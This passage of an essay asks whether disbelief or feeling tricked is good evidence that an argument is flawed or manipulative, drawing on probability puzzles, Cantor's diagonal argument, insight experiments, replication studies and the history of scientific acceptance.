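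Adeimantus's listeners have a point about small errors. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and each is 95% likely to be sound, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone can therefore find every step convincing and still reasonably doubt the conclusion, which is one reason some sensible people ignore clever arguments as a policy. If each step is 99.9% likely to be sound, the chance rises to about 98%. So the listeners' complaint is much stronger against a long chain of loosely worded claims about justice than against four lines of arithmetic.

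In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Meno*, Meno has given many speeches on virtue, but after a few questions from Socrates he can't say what it is. He accuses Socrates of putting a spell on him and compares him to the torpedo, a flat fish that numbs anyone who touches it. He adds that in a foreign city the authorities would probably arrest Socrates as a wizard.

Socrates then questions one of Meno's slaves, a boy. He draws a square with sides of two feet and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that gives an area of 16 square feet instead of 8. He tries three feet, gets 9, and admits that he doesn't know. The answer is the diagonal of the first square, about 2.83 feet. Socrates asks whether the numbing shock has harmed the boy, and Meno agrees that it has helped him, because he no longer thinks he knows. Minutes earlier, Meno had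 blamed magic for the same feeling in himself. The boy could check his answers by counting squares in the sand, but Meno had no comparable way to check whether his old speeches about virtue had been any good.

### Quine's paradoxes

In *The Ways of Paradox*, the philosopher W.V. Quine (1976) describes a paradox as any conclusion that sounds absurd at first but has an argument to support it. He sorts paradoxes by whether the conclusion is true.

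If a paradox's conclusion is true, Quine calls the paradox veridical. For example, Frederic, the hero of the comic opera *The Pirates of Penzance*, is 21 years old but has had only five birthdays. That sounds impossible until one learns that he was born on 29 February. If the conclusion is false and the argument hides a mistake, Quine calls the paradox falsidical. His example is a joke proof that 2 = 1, which he takes from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. He calls a paradox an antinomy if ordinary ways of reasoning lead to a contradiction and nobody can find the mistake. "This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true. Resolving an antinomy requires giving up or restricting some principle that everybody trusted.

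Sorting a paradox in this way requires knowing whether its conclusion is true and whether its argument contains a fallacy. How absurd it sounds doesn't matter, since all paradoxes sound absurd.

But Quine also claims that the surprise of a veridical paradox "quickly dissipates itself as we ponder the proof". If that were always true, a reflection test that gave people enough time would never raise a false alarm over a surprising truth. The surprise does fade quickly in Frederic's case, but players of the Monty Hall game still expected even odds after dozens of rounds. Quine himself allows for slower cases. He says that the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem, that no sound system of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic, "takes some sapping" before it stops seeming paradoxical. He also notes that even people who accepted that the Earth moves round the sun once called this the Copernican paradox.

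Pondering the proof may also be the wrong remedy. *The other ways of paradox*, a paper on Quine's scheme, points out that resolving a veridical paradox requires both showing that the conclusion is true and explaining away the appearance that it isn't. A proof can do the first without the second. Erdős still asked why he should swap after he had seen the simulation, because he wanted the explanation.

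### A box that looks wrong and an envelope that looks right

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle about three boxes. One contains two gold coins, another contains two silver coins, and the last contains one of each. You choose a box at random, take out a coin at random, and see that it is gold. What is the chance that the other coin in the box is gold too?

The chance that the other coin in the box is also gold is 2/3. You are equally likely to have drawn any of the three gold coins, and two of them share a box with another gold coin. One half is tempting because drawing a gold coin rules out the box with two silver coins, and only one of the two remaining boxes has a second gold coin.

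You can also see that one half must be wrong by imagining that you drew a silver coin. The same reasoning would give a one-half chance that the two coins match. Your answer would be one half whichever coin you drew, so it should also be one half before you draw. But before you draw, the chance of having a box with matching coins is 2/3, because two of the three boxes have them.

The two envelopes puzzle starts just as simply. Someone puts money in two envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other, and you pick one at random. Before you open it, you may swap. Call the amount in your envelope A. The other envelope holds either 2A or A/2, and each is equally likely, so on average it holds

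½ × 2A + ½ × A/2 = 5A/4.

Suppose one of two envelopes holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other seems equally likely to hold double or half your amount, so on average it holds 25% more than you have, and you should swap. Each step looks fine, and a person in a hurry might take the advice. But the same argument applies once you hold the other envelope, so you should swap back for another 25%, and keep swapping forever.

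Call the smaller amount a and the larger 2a. Half the time you hold a and gain a by swapping, and half the time you hold 2a and lose a, so the average gain is zero. The mistake was to let A stand for two different amounts. In the first term, where the other envelope holds more, A is a. In the second, A is 2a. Substituting these amounts gives an average of ½ × 2a + ½ × a = 3a/2 for the other envelope, which is also the average for the envelope you picked.

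Opening the envelope fixes the value of A, but the argument still fails. Suppose the envelopes contain either £10 and £20 or £20 and £40, and the two pairs are equally likely. If you find £20, the other envelope is equally likely to hold £10 or £40, an average of £25, so swapping gains 25% on average. If you find £10, swapping always gains £10, and if you find £40, it always loses £20. In four typical games you find £10 once, £20 twice and £40 once. Swapping every time gains £10, loses £10, gains £20 and loses £20, for a total of zero. The 25% gain could hold for every amount only if every pair in an endless series of doublings were equally likely, which is impossible because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

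The equiprobability bias that misleads Monty Hall players is behind both puzzles. In Bertrand's box, readers intuitively treat the two remaining boxes as equally likely, and the argument shows why they aren't. In the envelope puzzle, the argument itself assumes equal chances without justification, and readers rightly doubt the result. Someone who dislikes both conclusions but can't find a bad step in either argument can't tell from that feeling that only the envelope argument is wrong. She could find out by playing each game a few hundred times or by doing the algebra carefully.

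### Ana and the algebra

Ana, who has been doubting that 0.999… equals 1, might hear a different argument from the one her friend gave her. It is the usual classroom proof, and it looks a lot like De Morgan's joke:

| | "Proof" that 2 = 1 | Proof that 0.999… = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let x = 1 | Let x = 0.999… |
| Multiply | by x: x² = x | by 10: 10x = 9.999… |
| Subtract | 1: x² − 1 = x − 1 | x: 9x = 9 |
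| Divide | by x − 1: x + 1 = 1, so 2 = 1 | by 9: x = 1 |

The proof on the left fails in the last row, where it divides by x − 1, which is zero. The proof on the right divides by 9, so it doesn't have this error. But a student who has seen the false proof knows that a few lines of ordinary-looking algebra can end in nonsense, and she would have some reason to look hard at the next proof of the same shape.

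If she did, she might ask whether she can subtract one endless string of nines from another as if they were ordinary numbers. That is a good question, because the same move can fail. Let y = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …. Doubling it gives 2y = 2 + 4 + 8 + …, which is the original sum without its first term, so 2y = y − 1 and y = −1. But a sum of positive numbers can't be negative. The algebra fails because the sum grows without limit, so y never stood for a number. The running totals of 0.999…, which are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, instead get as close to 1 as anyone likes without passing it. Mathematicians define 0.999… as the number that these totals approach. Once Ana knows that, the subtraction is safe, but she hardly needs it, because the definition and her friend's remark about gaps already show that 0.999… equals 1.

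A person can agree to every line of the classroom proof except the last without being confused. The proof leaves out a step, which may well be the source of her discomfort. That step, the idea that an endless sum can have a finite total, is fairly recent. The Greek philosopher Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, because each time he reaches the place where the slow one was, the slow one has moved on. Zeno's mistake was to assume that infinitely many stretches of time must add up to for ever. Quine says the idea of a finite total would have seemed artificial to Zeno, so for him the paradox had no solution. Ana, who thinks of 0.999… as a number that keeps getting closer to 1 but never reaches it, is thinking about endless sums much as Zeno did.

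### The people who refute Cantor

The nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor proved that some infinite collections are larger than others. His diagonal argument takes a few lines. Suppose someone claims to have numbered all the decimals between 0 and 1, so that there is a decimal number 1, a decimal number 2, and so on through the whole numbers. Make a new decimal in this way. Its first digit is 5, unless the first decimal on the list has a 5 in first place, in which case it is 4. Choose its second digit by the same rule from the second digit of the second decimal, and carry on. The new decimal differs from every one on the list in at least one place, so the list left it out. The same thing happens with any list, so nobody can number all the decimals. (With only 4s and 5s to use, the new number can't be a disguised version of a listed one, as 0.999… is of 1.)

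The logician Wilfrid Hodges dedicates *An editor recalls some hopeless papers* (1998) to the two dozen or so people whose refutations of Cantor's diagonal argument had reached him as a referee or editor over about twenty years. He could not publish any of them. He wondered why so many people spent so much energy on a "harmless little argument" and why it made them angry, so he began to keep notes.

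Two dozen papers in twenty years is slightly more than one a year, while huge numbers of students learn the proof and move on, so the sample is lopsided, as it was with vos Savant's mail. But the writers Hodges discusses had thought about the argument for long enough to write a paper, and thinking about it took them further from the truth.

*What is wrong with Cantor's diagonal argument?* (Brady and Rush, 2008) reports that Brady, a long-time university teacher of logic, met a number of students who questioned the argument. They usually had no trouble with the idea of an infinite set, but they were amazed that there could be more than one size of infinity, and they doubted the proof because of that conclusion.

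Cantor's diagonal argument doesn't require anyone to finish writing the list or the new number, though people commonly worry that it does. It gives a rule that fixes each digit. In a remark that Johnson (1998), *Hodges' comments on criticisms of Cantor's diagonalization argument*, quoted to a mailing list of logicians, Hodges says that the validity of an argument never depends on what you or I do in the privacy of our imaginations, though imagination may help us find a valid argument. A computer program can check a proof of Cantor's theorem from the axioms of set theory in a handful of lines, and the check doesn't depend on whether the result seems odd.

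### Moving an "aha" from a word to a claim

Psychologists have studied the opposite feeling, the moment when something clicks, by inducing it. In Dougal and Schooler's experiments in *Discovery Misattribution*, people mistook the experience of solving an anagram for the experience of remembering the word. Those who had just solved one were more likely to think they had seen the word earlier on a list, whether or not they had.

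Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) used the same idea in *The dark side of Eureka* to test whether solving a puzzle could make a claim seem true. Their 300 participants read 26 statements, half of them false, each with one word scrambled. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a “dark side”*, gives two examples, the false statement "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea" (they belong to Australia) and the true statement that honeybees kill more people each year than all poisonous snakes. Participants had 20 seconds to solve each anagram, then saw the answer if they hadn't found it. They reported whether they had an aha moment and rated how true the statement was.

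Participants solved about 60% of the anagrams and had an aha moment on 39% of trials. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an aha moment, with average ratings 0.63 standard deviations higher (d = 0.63) than in the comparison trials. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen rating from the aha trials would be higher than one from the comparison trials about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

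In a larger follow-up, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) replaced the facts with 15 claims that nobody can prove or disprove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the word "illusion" scrambled. They recruited 1,500 Americans to rate each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), then repeated the study with another 1,500.

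| | Rating with an aha | Rating without | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 | 0.23 |
| Second sample | 7.34 | 6.52 | 0.25 |

This effect is small. By the same rough calculation, a rating from an aha trial is higher than one from a trial without an aha about 56 times in 100. Solving the word doesn't fully explain the effect, because among correctly solved anagrams, the ones with an aha still got higher ratings. A control group that read the complete claims without anagrams gave lower ratings overall, but that comparison is weak. After dropouts and exclusions, the first sample had 443 people in the anagram group and 807 in the control group, so the people who stayed with the anagrams may have differed from the rest.

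The researchers then made some people wait ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim. For them, the effect of the aha nearly disappeared (d = 0.03), compared with d = 0.23 for people who solved the anagram alongside the claim, as before. The researchers excluded many people from this experiment as well, and the group sizes they list add up to 559, though their tests use 676. When they looked only at correctly solved anagrams, the difference between waiting and not waiting was no longer statistically significant. The timing result therefore needs repeating. In the 2022 experiments, people also reported their aha after rating the claim, so finding a claim convincing might have made them remember one. But people reported about as many ahas for the most believable claims as for the least believable.

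In every experiment in the 2022 paper, people were much more likely to have solved an anagram correctly when it gave them an aha moment (d between 0.62 and 0.72). The aha was a good sign that the letters spelled "illusion", but people also treated it as slight evidence that free will is an illusion.

Experimenters can also make people feel the click of insight when they are wrong. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people had false insights mostly on anagrams that looked like words they had been led to expect, and these felt weaker than true insights. That difference might help someone recognise a false insight, but only if they have a true one to compare it with. In *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023), people who were warned in detail about false insights had fewer of them but still had some.

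### Clarity that someone else supplies

If a feeling can become attached to the wrong claim by accident, someone could also attach it deliberately. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people are vulnerable to this.

He argues that nobody can investigate everything for ever, so people treat the sense of clarity that usually comes with understanding as a rough sign that they have looked into a matter enough. Anyone who can produce that sense without the understanding can therefore get people to stop inquiring before they find what is wrong.

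To fake the feeling of understanding, a manipulator has to copy what real understanding is like. People who understand something can sort its parts quickly, see how they connect, come up with explanations and pass them on to others. So the manipulator offers a system of ideas that makes all of this feel easy. This is easier for him than for an honest teacher, who has to include the complications because they are true. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories and the neat numerical scores that large institutions use to measure what matters.

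This is a philosopher's argument, not an experiment, but the anagram studies support one part of it, that the feeling of having worked something out can raise belief in an unrelated claim. Laukkonen and colleagues mention QAnon, the American conspiracy theory whose anonymous source posted vague clues for followers to work out. Their delay result limits the comparison, because a feeling that fades in ten seconds can't sustain a whole worldview. A theory that kept its followers solving one clue after another might keep renewing the feeling, though no participant in these experiments saw more than a few dozen statements.

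If Nguyen is right, whether an argument feels like a trick is a poor test of whether it is manipulative, because a competent manipulator would want the listener to feel that everything makes sense. Cantor's proof is sound, yet it felt wrong to the people who wrote to Hodges.

### What the feeling tracks

Laukkonen and colleagues propose that the feeling of insight signals how well a new idea fits with what a person has already learned. That would explain why the feeling is usually reliable with anagrams, since adults have used the words of their own language for decades and what fits their knowledge of spelling is mostly correct. It would also explain why a surprising truth doesn't click and sometimes makes people want to write to the editor to object. The cases here fit this explanation. Brady's students, for example, had met plenty of collections but had never needed two sizes of infinity.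 However, none of the experiments tested the idea by making people feel tricked, so extending it from insight to the feeling of being tricked is a guess.

If the guess is right, the feeling is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it, and a person can't check those beliefs by examining the feeling. Laukkonen and colleagues recall the mathematician John Nash, who believed during his illness that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Other mathematicians could check his theorems, but when someone asked why he believed in the aliens, he said that these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

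Sometimes the feeling comes from a gap or error in the argument. Ana was uneasy about subtracting endless decimals because the proof had left out a step, and a reader may be uneasy about the envelopes because a letter changes its meaning halfway through a line. It can help to ask such a person where the trouble seems to be. But she needs the mathematics, not just her unease, to tell whether someone can fill the gap, as with 0.999…, or whether the argument fails there, as with the envelopes.

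Feeling tricked is also weak evidence that the speaker is dishonest, because a mistake and a manipulation can feel the same to the listener. A student might feel equally tricked by De Morgan's unsound proof, which he meant as a joke, and by the sound argument of Ana's friend, who was trying to help.

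## How much does disbelief tell us about whether a claim is false?

A strong defense of the reflection test is that people tell the stories of Semmelweis, Wegener and the Monty Hall problem because the doubters turned out to be wrong. Experts often reject new claims, and most of those claims are false, but hardly anyone writes books about them. So disbelief might still be a good sign that a claim is false or that an argument is a trick, even if it doesn't prove it.

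N-rays are one of the few false claims that people remember. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation that made a weak spark or a faintly glowing screen look slightly brighter in a dark room. Dozens of scientists in France reported seeing the effect, but physicists in Britain and Germany tried and saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy, where an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept reporting the same spectrum. After Wood described this in *Nature*, most physicists lost interest.

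The British and German physicists were right to doubt N-rays before anyone could say what Blondlot had done wrong. He seems to have been honest and to have seen what he expected to see.

### A thousand surprising arguments

How strongly disbelief counts as evidence against a claim depends on how often careful people reject flawed arguments, how often they reject sound ones, and the base rate of sound arguments. The base rate is the share of arguments of a given kind, or from a given source, that are sound. Nobody has measured these quantities for surprising arguments in general, so the figures in this example are made up.

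Suppose that 100 of 1,000 surprising arguments are sound, and that careful people reject 70% of the sound ones and 95% of the flawed ones.

| | Sound | Flawed | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 arguments | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The 925 they reject | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| The 75 they accept | 30 | 45 | 40% |

So learning that careful people rejected an argument should lower your estimate of the chance that it is sound only from 10% to 7.6%. The defender is right that most rejected arguments are flawed, but most of the arguments were flawed to begin with, and the rejection added little evidence. Acceptance is much more informative here, because these people accept few flawed arguments.

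If 900 of the 1,000 arguments are sound instead, and the same people are just as careful, they reject 630 sound arguments and 95 flawed ones, so 87% of the rejected arguments are sound. In both cases, rejection multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The results differ because the starting odds were so different. With these rejection rates, a rejected argument is more likely sound than not whenever more than about 58% of a source's arguments are sound.

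Sources vary widely in how often their surprising claims are false. An editor who, like Hodges, has read two dozen hopeless refutations of Cantor can reasonably expect a mistake in the next one before reading it. Many students also find a theorem in a good textbook absurd, but they should expect the mistake to be their own. For some sources, such as an AI system that its developer keeps retraining, the rate of false claims may also change over time.

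The example assumes that careful people reject 70% of sound but surprising arguments. If they rejected only 20%, 20 of the 875 rejected arguments would be sound, or 2.3%, and disbelief would be much better evidence that an argument is unsound. But 70% is plausible for some kinds of puzzle, since even larger majorities get the Monty Hall problem wrong.

We can't learn from famous cases how often rejected arguments are sound. If historians eventually wrote about all 70 of the sound arguments in the table that people rejected, and about one in a hundred of the 855 flawed ones, their books would describe about 79 rejected arguments, 89% of them sound. A reader might conclude that experts are nearly always wrong to reject a surprising argument, but in the table they are wrong 7.6% of the time.

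The record also leaves out true claims that experts rejected and nobody later revived. Historians can't tell these from false claims, so the number of vindicated claims is lower than the number of truths that experts rejected, and nobody knows by how much.

### Exploits are built to be believed

Under a reflection test, a rejected argument counts as an exploit, which is a stronger claim than calling it flawed. Most flawed arguments are not exploits. Blondlot, for example, deceived himself before he misled anyone else.

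Suppose that 100 of the 900 flawed arguments are exploits and the other 800 are honest mistakes. If careful people reject 95% of each kind, they reject 95 exploits. Exploits then make up 10.3% of the 925 arguments they reject, compared with 10% of all the arguments, so their disbelief is almost no evidence that an argument is an exploit.

But people who design exploits want others to believe them. A salesman drops a pitch that makes customers laugh and keeps the one that sells, so the pitches still in use are the ones that have worked on somebody. Suppose, then, that careful people reject only half of the exploits when they first hear them:

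| | Sound | Honest mistake | Exploit | Share that is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 arguments | 100 | 800 | 100 | 10% |
| The 880 they reject | 70 | 760 | 50 | 5.7% |
| The 120 they accept | 30 | 40 | 50 | 42% |

On these assumptions, disbelief is evidence against exploitation, and a person should worry more about the arguments that she found convincing.

That is too simple for some kinds of exploit. Someone who emails a million strangers asking for their bank details makes money even if only a few hundred believe him, so he has little reason to convince the rest. Almost everyone disbelieves such emails, and is right to be suspicious. The table fits better when an exploit is aimed at one person or a small audience, because the manipulator needs most of his targets to believe him.

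It also describes only first reactions, whereas a reflection test depends on the verdict after careful thought. Someone who believed a salesman on Saturday and feels cheated on Sunday has better evidence of manipulation than someone who never believed him, since the effect of an exploit often wears off this way. But sound arguments can also stop convincing people, as the one about 0.999… did for Ana overnight. Without some idea of how often each happens, she can't tell from her change of mind alone which kind of argument she heard.

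### Surprising results in psychology

Psychologists have repeated enough of their own studies to measure how much we can learn about a claim from how surprising it is. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, mostly with the original materials and with enough participants to detect the original effects. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the repetitions should have found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Only 35 (36%) did.

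The collaboration also rated how surprising each original result was. The more surprising results held up less often, with a correlation of −0.244 (0 would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one). If the 97 studies were split into a more surprising half and a less surprising half with the same correlation, roughly 24% of the more surprising results and 48% of the less surprising ones would have held up.

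So surprise was a weak guide to whether a finding would hold up. The strength of the original evidence was a somewhat better one. It is usually measured by the P value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a lower P value means stronger evidence. Of the 32 studies with P values below 0.001, 20 held up, compared with 2 of the 11 with P values above 0.04. The correlation between P value and success was −0.327. A reader surprised by a conclusion therefore had some reason to doubt it, but would have learned more from the P value.

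Bayes' rule explains why surprise should matter even if every researcher is honest. Suppose an experiment gives a significant result 80% of the time if the idea being tested is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A significant result then multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 0.80/0.05, which is 16. What that achieves depends on how plausible the idea was:

| Chance that the idea was true beforehand | After one significant result | After a second, independent one |
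|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |

A very surprising idea is therefore still probably false after one positive result, and becomes probable only after someone else has repeated that result. Real results are even less reliable, because many psychologists have admitted to questionable research practices, as Replication Index's *A Prediction Model of Replication Outcomes in Social and Cognitive Psychology* (2018) notes. A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the one that worked will get false positives much more often than 5% of the time.

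The Open Science Collaboration warns that a failed repetition does not prove the original claim was false. The setting or the participants may have differed in ways that mattered, or the new study may have missed a real effect.

Ordinary people can also spot some weak results. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to judge whether 27 well-known findings would hold up. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when told how strong the original evidence was. The researchers used signal detection theory to separate ability from a general leaning towards yes or no, because someone who doubts everything will correctly doubt every false finding without being able to tell false findings from true ones.

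If these people were about as likely to doubt a finding that held up as to believe one that failed, they doubted 59% of the findings that failed and 41% of those that held up. Their doubt would then have multiplied the odds of failure by 0.59/0.41, or about 1.4. The rejections in the made-up example multiplied the odds that an argument was flawed by almost the same amount, 0.95/0.70. When people have information about the evidence, the multiplier for their doubt rises to about 2.

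Hoogeveen and her colleagues conclude that "counterintuitive findings are the least likely to be replicated successfully", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, gives the example of a study claiming that looking at a statue could affect people. Its lead author later called the study "outright silly". But the magazine also points out that many real discoveries seemed ridiculous at first.

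People with money at stake did better. In another project, researchers repeated 21 social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. The Living Library describes a market in which each trader started with $100 and could buy shares that paid off if a given study's result held up. The final prices implied that 63% of the studies would hold up, and 62% did. The traders also gave better odds to the 13 studies that held up than to the 8 that failed. Their collective disbelief was a good guide, although they had two weeks to think, could watch each other's prices, and earned more if they were right.

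Much of the accuracy of disbelief still came from the base rate. In the 2015 project, 50% of the results from cognitive psychology replicated, but only 25% of those from social psychology did. Replication Index points out that betting on the base rate would be a simple way to predict the results. Someone who had never read a social psychology paper could have predicted failure every time and been right about 75% of them, but she would also have dismissed all the true results.

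This evidence covers only psychology findings. A surprising result in psychology usually depends on a limited sample of people, and luck or selective reporting can produce it. Once somebody has checked every line of a short proof, an odd conclusion doesn't make it more doubtful. Until then, a reader who suspects a mistake is in much the same position as the people who judged the psychology findings.

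### Do the doubters have to die?

Disbelief that lasts for years can be more informative than a first reaction, because the doubters have had time to learn more, but only if they would change their minds when the evidence improved. The German physicist Max Planck thought that most don't. He wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs not by convincing its opponents, "but rather because its opponents eventually die", and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, lasting disbelief depends more on the doubters' age than on whether the claim is false.

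The clearest test would be to check whether older scientists accept new theories more slowly. Hull, Tessner and Diamond did this for Darwin's theory of evolution in 1978. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, summarises a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869, which found that age had no influence on whether they accepted the theory. Only the few who had still not accepted it after 1869 were older, by almost ten years on average, than those who had accepted it earlier.

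For plate tectonics, the pattern was at first the opposite of what Planck expected. A study of 96 North American earth scientists used their publications to date when each began to work on the assumption that the crust moves. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap narrowed after 1966, when the evidence became much stronger, and then reversed. One plausible explanation is that backing an unpopular theory is riskier for a newcomer's career than for an established professor's, and that this risk fell once the theory became respectable.

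Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* says that plate tectonics went from fringe to total acceptance in ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight". That counts from the 1960s and ignores the decades in which geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. But the deaths of opponents don't explain its eventual acceptance very well. Willis and Schuchert, who led the opposition in America, both died in the 1940s, and their colleagues went on rejecting drift for about twenty years. Jeffreys, who lived until 1989, never accepted that the continents move, and most geologists changed their minds while he was still alive.

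The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from such cases that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. His examples include the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, whose theory of combustion was widely adopted within years, although his rival Joseph Priestley never accepted it. These examples show that scientists can come to accept a true theory quickly. But Mercier's examples are all theories that won, so they would not include a true theory that scientists never accepted.

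Age may matter more in everyday research than in scientific revolutions. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyzed the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to do so, which suggests that older scientists can help new ideas along.

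The best evidence for something like Planck's claim comes from Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used a program that finds medical papers on similar topics to identify the small fields these scientists had worked in. They then compared how many papers appeared in these fields before and after each death with the numbers in similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived.

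After a star died, publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields. Publications by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%, and after five years this increase had made up for the fall. The increase was greatest among papers that later became the most cited, with an estimated rise of about 38% for those in the top 1%. Many of the newcomers came from other fields and used ideas from outside to work on the field's main questions.

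Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journal posts to keep others out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. For older stars it was small and uncertain, which doesn't fit the idea that science advances when old scientists die. The newcomers didn't publish more overall, because they wrote fewer papers on their previous subjects.

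These results cover who publishes in a field, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. They do suggest that agreement among a field's active members can be misleading, because some people who would have disagreed are working on something else. Azoulay and colleagues also say that earlier tests gave little support to a separate idea, that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

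On balance, scientists' disbelief does respond to evidence, though unevenly. Suppose that over ten years the careful people in the worked example come to accept 60% of the sound arguments they had rejected and 5% of the flawed ones. They first rejected 70 sound arguments and 855 flawed ones, and they still reject 28 sound ones and about 812 flawed ones. The share of rejected arguments that are sound falls from 7.6% to 3.3%, so lasting disbelief is better evidence than a first reaction. But if 900 of the arguments were sound, people would still reject 252 sound arguments and about 90 flawed ones after ten years, so 74% of the lasting rejections would be mistakes.

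Waiting to see whether disbelief lasts helps only if people gain evidence in the meantime. North American geologists added little to their evidence about continental drift in the 1940s, so a geologist who still disbelieved it in 1950 was mostly repeating his earlier opinion.

### Refusing arguments you can't refute

When an argument leads to a conclusion that seems absurd, some people keep their old belief even if they can't find a flaw in the argument. There is a respectable case for this, though it sounds closed-minded.

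If an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion, the conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false should therefore give the premises at most a 1% chance of all being true, even if she doesn't know which one is wrong. For example, Zeno argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slower one who has a head start. People who heard the argument correctly went on believing that fast runners do overtake slow ones, long before anyone could say where it failed.

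Being unable to find a flaw in an argument also means little if you are bad at finding flaws. In the first version of the worked example, 100 of the 1,000 arguments are sound. Suppose an untrained reader finds no flaw in 95% of the sound arguments (she imagines one in the rest) and misses the flaw in 60% of the flawed ones. She can't refute 95 sound arguments and 540 flawed ones, so each has only a 15% chance of being sound. An expert who misses the flaw in only 10% of the flawed arguments is left with 95 sound ones and 90 flawed ones, which raises the chance to 51%. The policy therefore suits an amateur faced with a skilled arguer much better than it suits an expert in her own subject.

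Refusing to act on an argument just because you can't answer it also makes you harder to exploit. A manipulator can't talk you out of your savings just by being cleverer than you.

But vos Savant's critics could have defended themselves in the same way. They were sure that the odds were even, so they inferred that her arguments must contain a mistake. That inference was valid, but their certainty came from counting the remaining doors. Confidence that fast runners overtake slow ones comes from watching races, which is an external check. Rejecting an argument makes sense when your confidence rests on such a check, but much less when it rests on an intuition that the argument calls into question.

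The policy also protects whichever beliefs a person acquired first. If a cult recruits someone at nineteen and teaches her to ignore clever outsiders, the same rule that guards a sensible person against manipulation will keep her from listening to the friends who try to get her out.

The amateur who rejects every argument she can't refute avoids 540 errors but also rejects 95 truths. That is a good trade if errors and truths matter equally, but a bad one if accepting a truth does more than about six times as much good as accepting an error does harm. Some truths do far more good than that. In 1846, about 347 more women died in the doctors' clinic in Vienna than would have died at the midwives' death rate. A doctor who gave handwashing only a 10% chance of closing that gap could still have expected it to save about 35 lives a year, and it required only a basin of chlorine solution and left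 some hands sore.

A person can disbelieve an argument and still act on it when trying it risks little. Swindlers can exploit this by promising an enormous reward for a small payment, because a large enough reward seems to justify paying even when the chance of getting it is tiny. Handwashing was different because the clinic could count the deaths each month and stop if nothing changed, whereas a swindler usually tells the victim that he must pay a little more before the reward arrives.

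Someone who follows this policy can also decline to accept an argument without suspecting the person who made it, as Longwell did with continental drift. Ana could tell her friend that she can't find a mistake in the argument about 0.999… but still doesn't believe the conclusion, and that she would like to ask a mathematician.

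## Can the test be repaired so that it no longer condemns surprising truths?

Ana's idea of asking a mathematician already changes the reflection test, because her own opinion after an evening's thought no longer decides the result. A defender of the test could also give people more time, ask what an ideal reasoner would conclude, ask whether people approve of how someone tried to persuade them, let them debate the claim with others, or check the claim directly. A successful repair would stop the test from classifying vos Savant's answer, the case for handwashing and the case for continental drift as exploits, while still classifying the time-share pitch as one.

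### More time

Erdős needed a few days to accept the Monty Hall answer, so a test that waited a week before counting his disbelief would have avoided a false alarm. Cases in medicine and geology would need a much longer wait. Good evidence for handwashing was in print by 1849, but some doctors took decades to accept it. Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and most geologists accepted it only in the late 1960s, so a test would have had to wait more than fifty years to clear him. Jeffreys never accepted drift, so even that wait would have been too short for him.

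A long wait also makes the test useless for its main purpose. A man who wants his money back for a time-share needs a verdict this month. The delay also gives real manipulation time to take hold. A woman who joined a cult at nineteen may have doubts in the first month but none twenty years later, when her marriage, friends and job depend on the cult.

To set different waiting periods for different kinds of claims, perhaps a week for sales pitches and decades for theories about the Earth, the defender would have to know how long careful people take to accept a true claim of each kind. Nobody at the 1926 symposium on continental drift, for example, knew that the decisive evidence was forty years away.

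### An ideal reasoner

Idealised reflection gives the right verdict in all three cases, but nobody can observe that verdict, or predict it without already knowing the disputed facts.

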